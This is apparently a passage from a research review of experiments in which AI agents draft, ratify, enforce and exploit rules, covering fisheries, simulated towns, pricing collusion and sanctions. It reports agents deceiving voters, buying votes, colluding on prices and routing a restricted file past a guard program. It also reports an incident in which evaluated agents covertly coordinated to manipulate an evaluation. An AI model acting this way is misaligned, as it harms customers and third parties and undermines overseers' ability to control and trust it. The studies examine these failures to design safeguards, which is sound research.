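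These checks cover only what a law does in the current situation. In one run, Mistral Small 4 agents enacted a law to top up the savings of poor members, but its code never took the money out of the treasury. Nobody was poor enough to qualify at the time, so the dry run didn't reveal the error. Whenever the law later triggered a payment, the program detected that the money had no source and cancelled the payment.

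Five Qwen 3.5 122B agents unanimously passed a law that appeared to expel nobody. In the dry run, it set every catch limit to 7 and confirmed all five as members. But the law also capped each agent's catch at an equal share of the stock, and expelled any agent whose limit and savings together came to less than 7. With five agents, the equal share drops below 7 once the stock is under 35. Two rounds after the vote, the law expelled four of the five agents, but the run still counts as a success because nobody starved.

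### Authors expelled by their own laws

Of the 701 laws that could expel members, 689 named nobody in their code. They used a criterion, such as time in the group or position in a list, and the dry run showed whom that criterion selected. In the fatal version, 226 of the laws that went to a vote had dry runs that listed someone, and 120 of these laws listed their own author. Authors voted for 78% of the laws that spared them and 27% of the laws that listed them.

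These votes are some of the study's best evidence about foresight. The agent that wrote the law had chosen the criterion and had the current situation in its prompt, so it could have worked out that the law would expel it. Many agents apparently had not worked this out, though the votes alone can't rule out that some knew and were then unwilling to vote for their own law.

One Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent did vote itself out. Its law expelled four of the five agents, including the author, and passed by three votes to two, with three of the four expelled agents in favour. Of the 40 ordinary runs in the fatal version, this was the only one in which nobody starved. The law applied when the stock was below 28, a level at which the lake could support only one agent, so its arithmetic was sound. However, the author's notes in the code described a fair lottery, while the code sorted agents by how long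 they had been in the group. All five had been in it equally long, so the agent at the top of the program's list stayed.

### The same expulsion now or later

To find out why voters treated expulsion laws so differently, Rehm slightly changed a real law from one run. When the stock falls to a set threshold, this law limits everyone to the catch they need to survive and expels any agent whose last catch and savings total less than 7. In the test, one agent had last caught 5 tons and the others 7.

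The law applied at once if its threshold was above the current stock, and the dry run then listed the agent it would expel. The law applied only in a later crisis if the threshold was 10, and the dry run listed no effects. Rehm also wrote a harmless version of each law, which raised the same agent's catch limit instead of expelling it. The eight models cast 2,382 usable votes, one at a time and without extended reasoning.

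| What happens to the agent | Approval if the law applies now | Approval if it applies only when the stock falls to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The law expels it | 8.3% | 54.7% |
| The law raises its catch limit | 60.1% | 63.0% |

A law that expelled the agent instead of helping it received 52 percentage points less approval if it applied at once, but only 8 points less if it applied later. Most voters noticed the expulsion. The summary of the deferred law described it, and 67% of the voters who saw that summary mentioned it when they explained their votes. When Rehm replaced the summary with the full code, 80% mentioned it. Approval of both laws fell, but 35% still approved the deferred law, compared with 4% for the immediate one. Every Haiku voter who described the deferred expulsion approved the law, whereas GPT-5.4 Nano described it in 95% of its explanations and never approved the law in those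 cases.

Postponing the expulsion raised approval more than hiding the agent's name did. In a follow-up, voters approved an immediate expulsion 9% of the time when the ballot named the agent and 15% when it did not. They approved a deferred expulsion of an unnamed agent 55% of the time.

The voters could therefore foresee that the law might expel someone, but they were poor at working out whom. The ballot listed each agent's last catch, so a voter that had caught only 5 tons could have seen that it was the one at risk. Yet voters approved the deferred law 55% of the time when they were at risk themselves and 54% when another agent was. When Rehm added a sentence saying whom the law would expel, approval fell to 14% among voters at risk, but only to 51% when another agent was at risk. Voters evidently cared about their own expulsion but had not worked it out from the catch figures.

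The preference for later expulsion is harder to interpret. A law that applies only when the stock falls to 10 may never expel anyone, so a voter could understand it fully and still object to it less. But a stock of 10 can't support even one agent for long, so the law would expel agents too late to save the group. A voter who saw that would have had little reason to approve it.

The experiment measured ratification, and no agent was told to exploit a law. The results suggest that an agent that wanted to expel a rival could set the threshold just below the current stock, so that the dry run would list nobody and the law would take effect a round or two later.

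A rule-writer who didn't know the voters' instructions would also have trouble predicting the vote. In another test, Rehm asked for 5,760 votes on a law that expelled one named agent immediately. When scarcity was fatal, voters accepted their own expulsion 34% of the time. That share rose to 91% when the prompt praised sacrifice for the community and promised a reward for it, and fell to 2.5% when the prompt told them to put their own survival first. Almost all voters reported an ethical concern, whichever way they voted.

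In a smaller test on Qwen 3.5 Flash, an automated search looked for a message that would win approval for an unnecessary expulsion. It found one posing as an official correction, which falsely claimed that the lake could not feed everyone and that the agent facing expulsion had agreed to leave. With this message, approval rose from 3 of 40 votes to 37. An agent that wanted to pass a bad law might therefore have more success deceiving the voters than hiding a flaw in the code.

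### Points for winning a vote

In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), agents voted on laws that no program executed, so they did not have to live with the results as the agents in Rehm's fishery did. Hota and Jokinen gave ten open-weight models dilemmas about regulating AI, such as how to handle a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a law, argued for it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. The agent whose law won got 10 points, and agents whose laws tied got 5 each.

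This scoring rewarded agents for winning votes, regardless of what their laws would have done. Agents lost no points for proposing laws full of loopholes, and voters gained none for pointing the loopholes out. In groups containing all ten models, DeepSeek-R1 won 21 of 120 rounds, while Llama 3 and Gemma 3 won one each. These results may partly reflect how persuasive the models are, but they don't show which model writes sound laws.

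The scoring also had a loophole. If all five agents in a group vote for themselves, they tie and each gets 5 points. If one proposal wins, its author gets 10 points and the others get nothing, an average of 2. A group that cared only about points would therefore do best by never passing a law.

Some groups came close to doing this. In groups of five copies of the same model, Llama 2 agents voted for themselves 87% of the time and Qwen3 agents 74%. In the mixed groups, the rate ranged from 3% for Gemma 3 to 44% for Llama 3, and a quarter of the rounds had no winner. Hota and Jokinen attribute the difference to the variety of models, but the mixed groups also had ten members instead of five. The self-votes also don't show that any model had noticed the loophole, since an agent that simply preferred its own proposal would vote the same way.

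### Repairing laws after the harm

*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulated a company and three workers in an isolated town for four months, with DeepSeek-Chat making all the decisions. The company wanted profit, which gave it a reason to look for gaps in the law, and the workers wanted better pay, hours and safety. A separate legislator agent reviewed the lawsuits and could add, change or remove laws, but neither the company nor the workers had a vote.

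The company cut wages, lengthened hours or spent less on safety, depending on what the law did not yet cover. When the legislator closed one gap, the company moved to another, which Wang and colleagues call a "cat-and-mouse" dynamic. The models in SocioHack behaved similarly when they faced a growing list of patches. But in Wang and colleagues' study, the legislator responded only after workers had suffered each abuse and sued, and it began to do so only in the second month.

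These repairs helped the workers. Their average score on a welfare index was 67.5 when laws could develop from nothing, compared with 58.8 when there was no law. At first, however, workers were slightly better off without law. Those without it went on strike and damaged property, which won some concessions, while those who had courts filed lawsuits that no law yet supported.

In another version, the researchers supplied laws on minimum wages, overtime and safety spending from the start, and average welfare was 74.7. This gives a rough idea of what a legislator with foresight could add. But the researchers knew which abuses were likely when they wrote the laws, and with six simulations per version the results overlap considerably.

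Some of the company's tactics broke the law rather than exploiting loopholes. Under a minimum wage of 30, it might offer 29.50 to see whether the workers would object, then restore the legal wage when they sued. If a company only has to repay what it withheld, it risks little by trying this, and a clearer definition of the minimum wage would not deter it.

The company could also use the legal system against the workers. In one version, any ruling or law that favoured the workers had a 70% chance of being switched to favour the company. The company then filed an average of 4.3 lawsuits per simulation, up from 0.8, while the workers' lawsuits fell from 7 to 3.7.

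### Rules that nobody enforced

Agents can also pass laws that have no effect. In *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), ten agents ran a simulated town for 15 days, with more than 120 tools for moving, talking, trading and voting. A proposal with at least 70% approval could add to the town's constitution, share out resources or punish an agent. The starting rules banned theft, violence, arson and deception, but nothing enforced these bans, as Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin point out in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026). Agents could report a crime at the police station, but the report had no effect.

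| Model running the agents | Alive after 15 days, out of 10 | Articles added to the constitution | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 32 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 12 | Extreme |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 15 | Medium |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 | Extreme |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | Low |

The figures come from one representative run per town, so they are weak evidence of how the models would rank in general. They do show that agents who pass laws do not always obey them. The Gemini agents kept adding to their constitution while crime rose almost steadily. The Claude agents committed no violence, theft or arson, but Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases of deception, mostly agents begging for credits and claiming to have none when their accounts held some. The Claude agents cast 98% of their 332 votes in favour of proposals, which suggests little scrutiny. Akkil and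 colleagues did not measure whether the agents followed the articles they added.

In the mixed town, the agents approved a proposal to create a new member. The town's records listed the proposal as implemented, and two of the survivors published a letter welcoming the new agent, but it never appeared.

Some agents also tried to exploit the voting. In the Grok town alone, agents offered to buy votes about 25 times. Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed deals across all five towns. One was a swap of votes, and in the other the seller publicly rejected the payment and returned it.

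### What enforcement changed

Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt a smaller version of the town to test enforcement. They used only Grok agents, because the original Grok town had been very violent, and ran the new town for two or three simulated days at a time. In some runs, software blocked every attempt to punch, intimidate, steal or burn. In others, the software allowed these crimes, but a victim or witness could report them, and the offender lost influence if the report was proven.

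In five runs of each kind, the agents committed 191 crimes without enforcement, none when software blocked them, and about 260 when the only remedy was punishment. Few victims walked to the police station to report a crime. When the researchers let agents report from anywhere, the agents reported about a third of crimes. A signed record of every action then proved 92% of the reports, compared with 42% when proof depended on witnesses.

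Even if every report was proven, the punishment was too weak to deter crime. By the researchers' rough calculation, an offender gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report of it was proven. With a third of crimes reported, the expected loss was about 0.33 × 210 = 69 points, which was less than the gain. Agents would have had to report more than 80/210, or 38%, of crimes to make obeying the rule the better choice.

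A harsher penalty might not have worked either. One agent, Anchor, whose profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", committed 86% of the crimes in these runs and received 54 of the 57 punishments. Punished agents typically committed another crime one simulated hour later. In its reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict rather than as a setback, so a rule-writer who assumed that every agent wanted to keep its influence would have misjudged Anchor.

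Blocking crimes outright avoids this problem, but only for actions on the list. In one run, the software allowed a limited number of each crime, and agents that had used up the allowance for intimidation turned to punching.

These laws also need an honest enforcer, which is again Hurwicz's problem of the guardians. The researchers divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them run the enforcement software. When that organisation cheated, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints and upheld all 55 of its false accusations. The same cheating achieved nothing when every organisation checked the others' actions against a shared record. Under the dishonest enforcer, the other organisations' agents complained more on the second day than on the first, though no complaint had succeeded. None of them proposed expelling an agent of the cheating organisation,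 although the rules allowed it.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues helped design the system behind the shared record, so they have an interest in its success, but they preregistered their hypotheses and published every run. Researchers chose the list of forbidden actions. The agents did not write it or vote on it, and a list they wrote themselves might have had more gaps.

### How the experiments compare

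None of these experiments had agents write a law, vote on it and live under it while another agent was rewarded for getting around it. Rehm's fishery has no agent looking for loopholes, and the simulation by Wang and colleagues has no vote.

| Study | Who writes the rules | Who votes | Does anything carry them out? | Does anyone try to exploit them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehm | The five agents | The same agents, by majority | Yes, as code in every round | No agent has this task |
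| Hota and Jokinen | Every agent | The same agents, one vote each | No | No, they compete only for votes |
| Wang and colleagues | A separate legislator, after lawsuits | Nobody | Yes, through a simulated court | Yes, the company |
| Akkil and colleagues | Researchers at first, then the agents | The agents, with 70% needed | Some proposals take effect, but nothing enforces the bans | No agent has this task, but some break rules or try to buy votes |
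| Hyland-Wood and colleagues | Researchers, for the enforced rules | Nobody, on the enforced rules | Yes, by refusal or punishment | One agent seeks conflict, and in some runs the enforcer cheats |

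## What is needed before agents' own rules can be relied on

The case for letting agents set the terms they live under depends on four premises:

1. The agents that write a rule can foresee how participants as capable as themselves will exploit it.
2. The group adopts the sound draft.
3. The agents bound by the rule can't tamper with its enforcement.
4. The rule also serves people outside the group.

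The experiments partly support the first premise. The main model in SocioHack found many real loopholes but often failed to recognise them as exploitative. Stronger models probably do better, but the participants will also be stronger and can keep searching for loopholes while the rule is in force, whereas the rule-writer has to finish before the vote.

The second premise can fail even if the first holds. The agents in Rehm's fishery voted down laws that could have saved the group, but they often accepted expulsions that would come later. B rejected the auction with rebates because a lottery suited it better.

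### Keeping enforcement out of the members' reach

Agents often break contracts when they benefit from doing so. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues warn that the agents' principals may encourage this, and conclude that contracts between agents will need the backing of real institutions.

Enforcement needs a record of what happened, and software or agents have to act on it. In the simulated town that Hyland-Wood and colleagues built, signing every action left crime at the same level as in the unsigned runs until software or victims used the record. Offenders also went on to target the victims who had reported them.

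The agents in that town had no way to attack the record. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) tested a weaker arrangement. A planning agent at one organisation held a confidential file and could give the work to a colleague or to a better-paying specialist at another organisation. A guard program checked the file's current permission before allowing a transfer. In some scenarios, an ordinary edit such as relabelling the file switched that permission to "allowed", although the original restriction still applied.

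In 96 such episodes, the file improperly reached the other organisation 22 times when the guard relied on the current permission, and never when it checked a fixed record of the original restriction. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the 22, Mistral Small 4 for the other four, and GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for none. The prompt told the models what the guard checked, but did not tell them to look for a loophole.

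A written rule sometimes works without any guard. Across 384 episodes, a detailed instruction explaining that edits do not lift the restriction led to no violations or attempts, while a brief version led to 27 violations. But agents had little to gain by breaking the rule in these tasks, since doing so was worth 10 points and asking for approval was worth 9.

### Good for the members, bad for everyone else

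Incentive compatibility concerns only a rule's participants. Suppose the operator offers the block of computing time to A, B and C in a second-price auction, which would earn it 7. The three could first hold the auction with rebates among themselves and agree that only its winner will bid in the operator's auction. A then gets the block from the operator for nothing and pays 7 to the group, which returns 5 as rebates and gives the other 2 to someone outside.

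Truthful bidding is each member's best strategy in the private auction. No member gains by breaking the agreement afterwards, because A still bids 9 in the operator's auction and B would have to pay 9 for a block it values at 7. The agents have designed a good rule for themselves, but it is a bidding ring, and the operator receives 0 instead of 7.

Sellers can do the same with prices by forming a cartel, an agreement among competitors to keep prices high. A cartel lasts if each member expects to lose by undercutting the others, so customers overpay for longer when its rule works better for the members.

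### High prices without instructions to collude

Agents may not even need an agreement to collude. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The prompt set the goal of earning the highest long-run profit and did not mention colluding or retaliating, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. Each unit cost 1 to make. At that cost, competing firms would charge 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92.

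When one prompt included an instruction not to undermine profitability, the firms' combined profits came close to a monopolist's. When another included a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually sells more, prices still averaged about 1.69. When the researchers repeated the first version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, and profits were about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

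Trying to avoid a price war seems to be part of the reason. Replacing a GPT-4 agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding one raised its next price by 0.039 on average, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038.

Agents can also keep bids low. In repeated first-price auctions, two GPT-4 bidders with the same value v should bid each other up to about v. When told in the prompt that lower winning bids mean higher profits, the bidders often bid well below v, and each made an average profit of 11.5% of v. When told that higher bids win more often, they made 0.6%.

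High prices alone don't prove that anyone is enforcing a cartel. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) made copies of running markets, forced one agent in each copy to cut its price, and measured how its rival reacted. Of nine prompted pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut, and only two of its eight sessions resembled a cartel. Other models' cartel-like outcomes came mostly from fixed habits, such as anchoring on particular numbers whatever the unit of currency. Customers lose in both cases, but making retaliation harder could only break an enforced cartel. It would not help with an agent that misreads its market.

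Reading the agents' reasoning won't reliably distinguish the harmful cases from the harmless ones. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine models and found no consistent relationship between how faithfully a model's written reasoning reflected its behaviour and how much it colluded.

### Making collusion unprofitable

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether public sanctions could stop collusion in a Cournot market, where firms choose quantities and the total determines the price. Two firms could each make two products. In the earlier study that they set out to replicate, each firm made one product at a cost of 40 and the other at 50, and a product's price was 100 minus half the total quantity. The firms can collude by dividing the market, so that each makes only the product it makes more cheaply. The effects per round follow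 from these figures:

| | Firms compete | Firms divide the market |
|---|---|---|
| Price of each product | 63.33 | 70 |
| Profit of each firm | 1,444 | 1,800 |
| Buyers' gain, both products | 2,689 | 1,800 |

Each firm gains 356 by colluding, and buyers lose 889. The paper's condition for deterring this is

p × S ≥ Δπ,

where p is the probability that collusion leads to a sanction, S is the expected loss from the sanction, and Δπ is the gain from colluding, here 356. The fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, rising with repeated violations. On a profit of 1,800, the lowest fine is 630, so it deters only if p is at least 56%. A fine of 1,350 needs 26%, and one of 1,800 needs 20%.

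The condition has to compare gains and fines over the same length of time. If the firms collude for five rounds before being fined, each gains 1,778, and a single fine of 1,800 barely cancels that gain, even if the fine is certain. In the experiment, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average, so deterrence depended on further fines.

The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with a copy of itself and with each of the others. They ran 90 markets under each of three arrangements. In one, the prompt contained a written ban on collusion. In another, a program monitored the public quantities and market shares and applied published sanctions, starting with a warning and rising to fines and suspension.

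| Arrangement | Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.1 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.0 | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and sanctions | 1.8 | 5.6% |

The program issued 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs.

How much buyers gained is less clear, because the score measures how far firms specialise and how concentrated each product's sales are, which the program also punished. Suppose each firm makes 35 units of the product it makes more cheaply and 25 of the other. The price is again 70, and each firm earns 1,550, 106 more than under competition. Yet the firms score 0 for collusion because they are less specialised than real competitors would be. The program's separate check for quantities that stay too similar might catch them. Profits fell under sanctions, but partly because of the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and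 colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds.

The written ban may not fail in every setting either. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a plain instruction to avoid collusion brought prices down to between 1.03 and 1.05, close to cost and below the competitive level. Differences between agents also weakened collusion in that study, although differences in model size alone had little effect. In the Cournot experiment, however, mixed pairs colluded about as much as identical ones. Many studies of this kind use only two agents and a fixed protocol, as *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out, so their results may not carry over to larger markets.

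### Events that the rule cannot tell apart

Rules also fail when something happens that their authors did not provide for. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argue that self-interested agents will then fall short of the best outcome under any realistic mechanism. They define a rule's limits by the events it treats the same way. If the best action differs between two such events, the rule will be wrong for at least one of them.

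Let W*(ω) be the highest total payoff possible in event ω, and W(M, ω) the best total that self-interested agents can reach in equilibrium under mechanism M. The expected welfare gap is

Δ(M) = E[W*(ω) − W(M, ω)].

The theorem proves that this gap is positive for every available mechanism, assuming that under each one there is some probability of an event in which the best outcome isn't an equilibrium. The proof is short because the total must be below the best possible in any such event. The dispute is over how often the assumption holds.

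Huang and colleagues accept that their result fails if a rule can cover every relevant event or attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. It can also fail if an agent has information that the rule doesn't include. The earlier clause that let B cancel a computing job for a fee worked because B knew its own costs. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that agents face the same game in all events that the rule doesn't distinguish.

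Hidden effort is harder to deal with. Suppose A has to clear a shared disk. Doing it carefully costs A 1 and saves B 2, but nobody can check. No payment can depend on A's care, so a self-interested A is careless and the group loses 1. A prosocial agent instead maximises

V = u + λW,

where u is its own payoff, W is the group's total and λ is the weight it puts on that total. Taking care lowers u by 1 and raises W by 1, so A is careful if λ is above 1.

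The researchers tested this on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. In their versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, each player chose whether to cooperate and how much effort to make. A contract enforced in code could depend on cooperation but not on effort. A score of 100 means players always reached the highest total.

| Instruction to the agents | Prisoner's dilemma, no contract | Prisoner's dilemma, contract | Stag hunt, no contract | Stag hunt, contract |
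|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0 | 39 | 15 | 32 |
| Neither | 9 | 87 | 28 | 82 |
| Maximise the group's total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

The last row mainly shows that models can follow an instruction to maximise the total. The row above it is more informative, because agents with a contract and no instruction about whose payoff to pursue came fairly close to the best total. Hidden effort therefore did much less damage when nobody had told the agents to be selfish, but many principals will tell them to be.

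### Would prosocial agents survive competition?

Principals choose the agents that act for them and may drop one that gives up profit for the sake of others. When Fish and colleagues paired an agent that tended to keep prices high with one more inclined to undercut, the undercutter earned more. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can cause a prosocial group to collapse, and that it gains more than the others if it is the only one exploiting the group.

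They suggest that agents could inspect one another's code before dealing with each other. But they produced the prosocial disposition with a few lines in the prompt, which a principal can delete after the inspection. Contracts may protect agents better, since cooperation under contracts survived competition between models in Tewolde and colleagues' simulated population.

Agents would also have to be prosocial towards non-participants whom their actions affect, such as the buyers in the Cournot market. W adds up only the participants' payoffs, and agents that were prosocial only towards each other would be better at acting as a cartel. Two firms that each maximised their joint profit would divide the products between them without any agreement, at the buyers' expense.

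### The cost of changing the rules often

A group could respond to each exploit by amending its rule. Xufeng He (2026), in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, simulated markets of 80 firms over 240 periods to see how well this works. The firms were simple programs, not language models. They learned by trial and error how close to go to a legal limit, and they copied profitable rivals. Their costs and harms were invented.

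| Rule | Firms just inside the limit | Consumer harm | Amount of rule change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 36.7% | 0.175 | 0 |
| Precise and fixed | 41.1% | 0.202 | 0 |
| Precise, updated in response to harm or crowding at the limit | 40.9% | 0.194 | 0.24 |
| Precise, adjusted by a learning regulator | 38.2% | 0.183 | 3.11 |
| Precise, updated, with outcome checks and random audits | 38.0% | 0.177 | 0.20 |

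A limit precise enough for software to apply was also easier for firms to find. Ordinary updates reduced harm a little but did not reliably move firms away from the limit, because each new rule has a limit of its own. The learning regulator changed the rules about thirteen times as much as ordinary updating did, and still left more harm than the last design. Each change also means that honest participants have to work out again what the rule requires.

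Outcome checks let the regulator step in when a firm causes harm while staying inside the limit. In the last design, removing these checks raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random element from the audits raised it only to 0.179. Even with both features, harm was no lower than under the vague rule.

Language models too can request the maximum allowed when they need less. In an experiment by Abdullah X, four agents shared 100 units of computing, and the system cut any request above 30 to 30. When agents that needed less than 30 were told about the cap, the number of requests for exactly 30 rose from 0 to 7 out of 256. When the prompt asked them to maximise everyone's welfare, the number rose from 2 to 16. A short instruction to request only what the task needed reduced both numbers to 0.

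### Which failure does each safeguard address?

**Exploit search by a separate model** can find exploits that the rule-writer misses. The searcher should be at least as capable as the participants and, if possible, built on a different model, since the exploit a participant finds first depends partly on its habits. It should also test each patch together with all the earlier ones. A searcher that works for one of the members has a reason to withhold the best exploit it finds, so it should work for a party with no stake in the rule.

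**Dry runs over future states** can reveal delayed effects. Running the fishery's laws at every stock level, with savings low, would have exposed the law that unexpectedly expelled four agents. The fishery is simple enough for such a search, but a system with ten variables that each take ten values has ten billion states. Systems that large have to be tested on samples, and a rule can pass sampled tests of regret and still reward a lie in an untested setting. A dry run also shows only the effects it measures, so these should include the prices that outsiders pay.

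A group can address misreporting by using a type of rule proven to remove the incentive for it, such as the second-price auction. The group then needs to check only that the proof's conditions hold. But the bidding ring meets those conditions and still harms outsiders, so such a proof does not protect them.

Deposits deter breach of contract if they are large enough to meet the same condition as a fine. But they support harmful contracts equally well. In the divided Cournot market, a firm could gain 200 a round by also selling its rival's product, so a forfeitable deposit of slightly more than 200 for each round would stop either firm from breaking the cartel agreement.

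**Expiry dates** address rules that outlive their purpose. Huang and colleagues also ran a fishery experiment, in which agents often set catch limits well below what the fish stock could sustain. When a contract in force was provably inefficient, the agents renegotiated it in only 12.2% of rounds. An expiry date would have made them decide whether to renew it. But it also creates a last round in which no agent fears losing a future deal, and it lets a member that prefers having no rule try to block renewal. Frequent expiry would also bring back the problems of constant change.

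**Outside enforcement** addresses members that control the judge or the record. It is only as reliable as the information it uses, as the edited file permissions showed, and it requires an honest enforcer. A record that every organisation checks for itself removes the need to trust a single enforcer, but a valid message in it can still be misleading. It also doesn't protect a customer who isn't one of the parties.

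**Human ratification** is the only one of these safeguards that can address the rule's purpose directly, but its value depends on who decides. The owners of two firms might gladly approve a rule that raises both firms' profits, so their customers need a say too. The people deciding also need more than a summary, since agents that read accurate summaries still approved laws without working out how those laws would affect them. If a group amended its rules every day, its human readers would soon be exhausted. None of these experiments tested human ratification, so we don't know how well people would do.

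### Institutions built for agents

Some researchers want to design whole institutions for AI agents instead of adding safeguards one at a time. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) opens with an incident from July 2026, in which agents meant to work in isolation during an OpenAI evaluation found a way to communicate and organised efforts to manipulate the evaluation. The paper proposes seven principles. Agents should contribute to shared work in return for its benefits, and anyone with authority should be accountable for how they use it, with their decisions open to appeal. Institutions should separate functions that conflict, keep judgements independent, reward criticism and correction, and revise their own rules. Humans should set the goals and decide which risks are acceptable, and they should be accountable to the people affected.

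In a scientific journal run by agents, for example, an operator would earn credits when its agent wrote adequate reviews, and would spend them on submissions. Reviewers would record their judgements before seeing one another's. They would come from different operators and, where possible, different model families. Agreement between copies of the same model is weak evidence, because they may all make the same mistake.

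Many human institutions rely on lasting identities, which agents don't necessarily have. Suppose one of the Cournot firms faces a fine of 630, but its owner can abandon the agent and start a fresh copy under a new name for 50. The effective penalty is 50, which is less than the 356 gained by colluding, so even certain detection would not deter collusion. Törnberg would therefore hold an identifiable person or organisation responsible, using records of what each agent did and which model it used. That restores the penalty only if the person or organisation can't also avoid the fine by taking a new identity.

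Törnberg also expects agents to exploit the new institutions. They may collect credits by writing superficial reviews or trade favourable ones, and established reviewers may take over the positions of authority. Principles that work for people may fail for agents, so Törnberg proposes running matched groups of agents under different rules and comparing the results. Such experiments can measure whether agents keep to the goals they were given, but not whether those goals are legitimate. Törnberg runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents built on several of the same principles, and so has an interest in their success.
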